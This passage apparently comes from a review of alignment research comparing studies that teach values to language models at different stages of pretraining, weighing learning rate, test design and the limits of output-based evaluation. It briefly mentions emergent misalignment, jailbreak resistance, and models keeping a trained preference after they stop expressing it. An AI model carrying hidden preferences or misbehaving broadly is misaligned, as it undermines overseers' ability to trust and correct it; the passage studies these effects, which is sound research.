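These models had gone through two stages of training. In models with three stages, fine-tuning flipped 28 per cent of the answers if the first leaning was Democratic and 83 per cent if it was Republican. New training brought back an old leaning more easily than it created a new one. When the models were only prompted, those whose leaning had changed during training resisted most, and those that had started neutral gave way. The figures come from one model and one topic, but they suggest that a first preference can still affect a model after it has stopped expressing that preference.

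### Timing, amount or learning rate

The sharpest conflict is over late teaching. Tice and colleagues found that it did almost as well as teaching throughout, while Minder and colleagues found that it hardly changed a model's values. The amount of data can't explain the difference. In Tice's study, the model taught throughout saw eleven times as many documents as the one taught late, yet did only slightly better. Minder's models learned from equal amounts, and the gap between them was wide.

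The learning rate is a more plausible explanation. Tice and colleagues raised it again at the start of midtraining, so their late documents could change the weights a lot. In Minder's midtraining, the rate was falling. But the late model still learned to resist jailbreaks, so the lower rate can't have blocked all learning. Rerunning Minder's late condition with a higher rate would show how much the rate matters.

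The tests also differed in how closely they resembled the material used to teach the values. Tice's documents showed AIs making the kind of choice tested in the scenarios. Minder's comments were about ordinary web pages, so the model had to generalize from them to an AI facing a dilemma. Early teaching may matter more when a value must be applied to unfamiliar cases. Minder's results suggest this, because the early model's lead was widest on the dilemmas and absent on jailbreaks, which resemble the safety examples from post-training.

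This would also reconcile Minder's findings with Sam's. Minder's and Feng's articles both cite Sam's study as evidence that starting earlier is better, but only some of its tests support that. Sam and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, and Minder and colleagues did not find an early start best on that measure either.

None of the pretraining studies taught values early and then stopped. The "early" models of Tice, Sam and Minder kept receiving the material until the end of pretraining, and Feng and colleagues spread theirs over the whole stage. The results therefore favour long exposure over a late burst, but provide little evidence on whether the first part of pretraining is special. Testing that would require giving the same texts to one model in the first fifth of pretraining and to another in the last fifth, with a constant learning rate and identical training afterwards.

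### What the outputs can reveal

All of these studies measure a model's outputs on a test, and the model may act differently elsewhere. Feng's models were equally good at music, but chemistry revealed how differently they had learned it. Liu's models gave similar answers and then responded very differently to pressure.

The tests are also simple. Tice's scenarios offer two options and end after one reply. Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to each option in a dilemma, because small models often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. Preferring the honest option on such a test is quite different from acting honestly throughout a long task with real tools, which models of this size can't carry out.

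A test can miss a value altogether. When Minder and colleagues replaced their matched example conversations with ordinary ones, the early model lost most of its advantage on the dilemmas, although its pretraining was the same. A researcher who saw only this second version might have concluded that early teaching had failed. Minder and colleagues argue that post-training has to connect the assistant to the character the model learned in pretraining.

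Good results on one test may not carry over to other threats either. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

A model can even acquire a preference from text about unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models only on their politically slanted models' answers to mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions, and the smaller models picked up the slant.
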